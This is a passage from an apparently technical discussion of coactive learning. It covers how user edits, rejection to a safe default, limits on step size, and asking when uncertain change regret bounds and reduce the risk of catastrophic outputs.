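The lower bound also applies only to a proxy fixed in advance. Marklund and colleagues expect an agent to do better if it keeps updating its proxy from feedback, but they leave open when this would prevent catastrophe. Regret bounds for corrections are relevant to this question, but they apply only when utility is a weighted sum of measured attributes and a single bad round isn't catastrophic.

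### Ways to restore the conditions of the bounds

Designers can avoid many of these problems by changing the correction process rather than the learning rule. For example, they can let users correct a plan before the system carries it out. The system then carries out the corrected plan, so the loss in a round is (1 − α) · gap + ξ rather than the full gap.

By itself, this may not help enough. If the gap is 200 and the user can improve the plan by only 10 units, the system still carries out a plan 190 units below the best. It helps more if the user can also reject the plan in favour of a safe default, such as doing nothing. Suppose R = 100 and the default is 50 units below the best output. Rejecting the worst plan then gains 150 units with hardly any effort. If the user always picks the better of rejecting and editing, α is at least 1/6 instead of 1/20, and the number of rounds in the bound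 falls from 64 million to 5.8 million. The system also never carries out a plan more than 50 units below the best.

This requires the user to recognise a bad plan. It also requires a default that really is safe, which a self-driving car in the fast lane may not have.

Designers can also limit how far the system may move in one round. The perceptron's proof uses only differences between feature vectors, so r can replace R in the bound if every output and correction stays within a distance r of some reference, such as the last approved output. With α = 0.5, a system with a reach of 1,000 and a limit of 10 again needs 6,400 rounds instead of 64 million. A fixed gain per correction also stops being a problem, because the gap within the limit no longer grows with the system's full reach.

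However, regret is now measured against the best output within the limit, which may be far worse than the best one overall. A system can also make a large change through many small steps. The user can correct each step, but the regret bound doesn't include the harm if the steps together lead to an irreversible outcome.

A system that asks when uncertain can get feedback before it does any damage, whereas in coactive learning the user reacts to a mistake the system has already made. If the objective is a weighted sum of attributes, the system can ask whenever any weights consistent with past corrections imply that its preferred output would lose more than a tolerable amount. If the user makes no errors and the feature map is complete, a system following this rule never risks a larger loss without asking first, because the true weights are always among those it checks.

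The difficulty is that a system that checks every doubt may ask many questions whose answers only confirm what it was going to do. The limit from Amin and colleagues applies to mistakes, so it doesn't restrict these questions. The delegation and mentor results do limit the number of questions, under their own assumptions. A limit on reach makes those assumptions easier to meet, because a system that stays close to approved outputs encounters fewer unfamiliar situations and has less to ask about.
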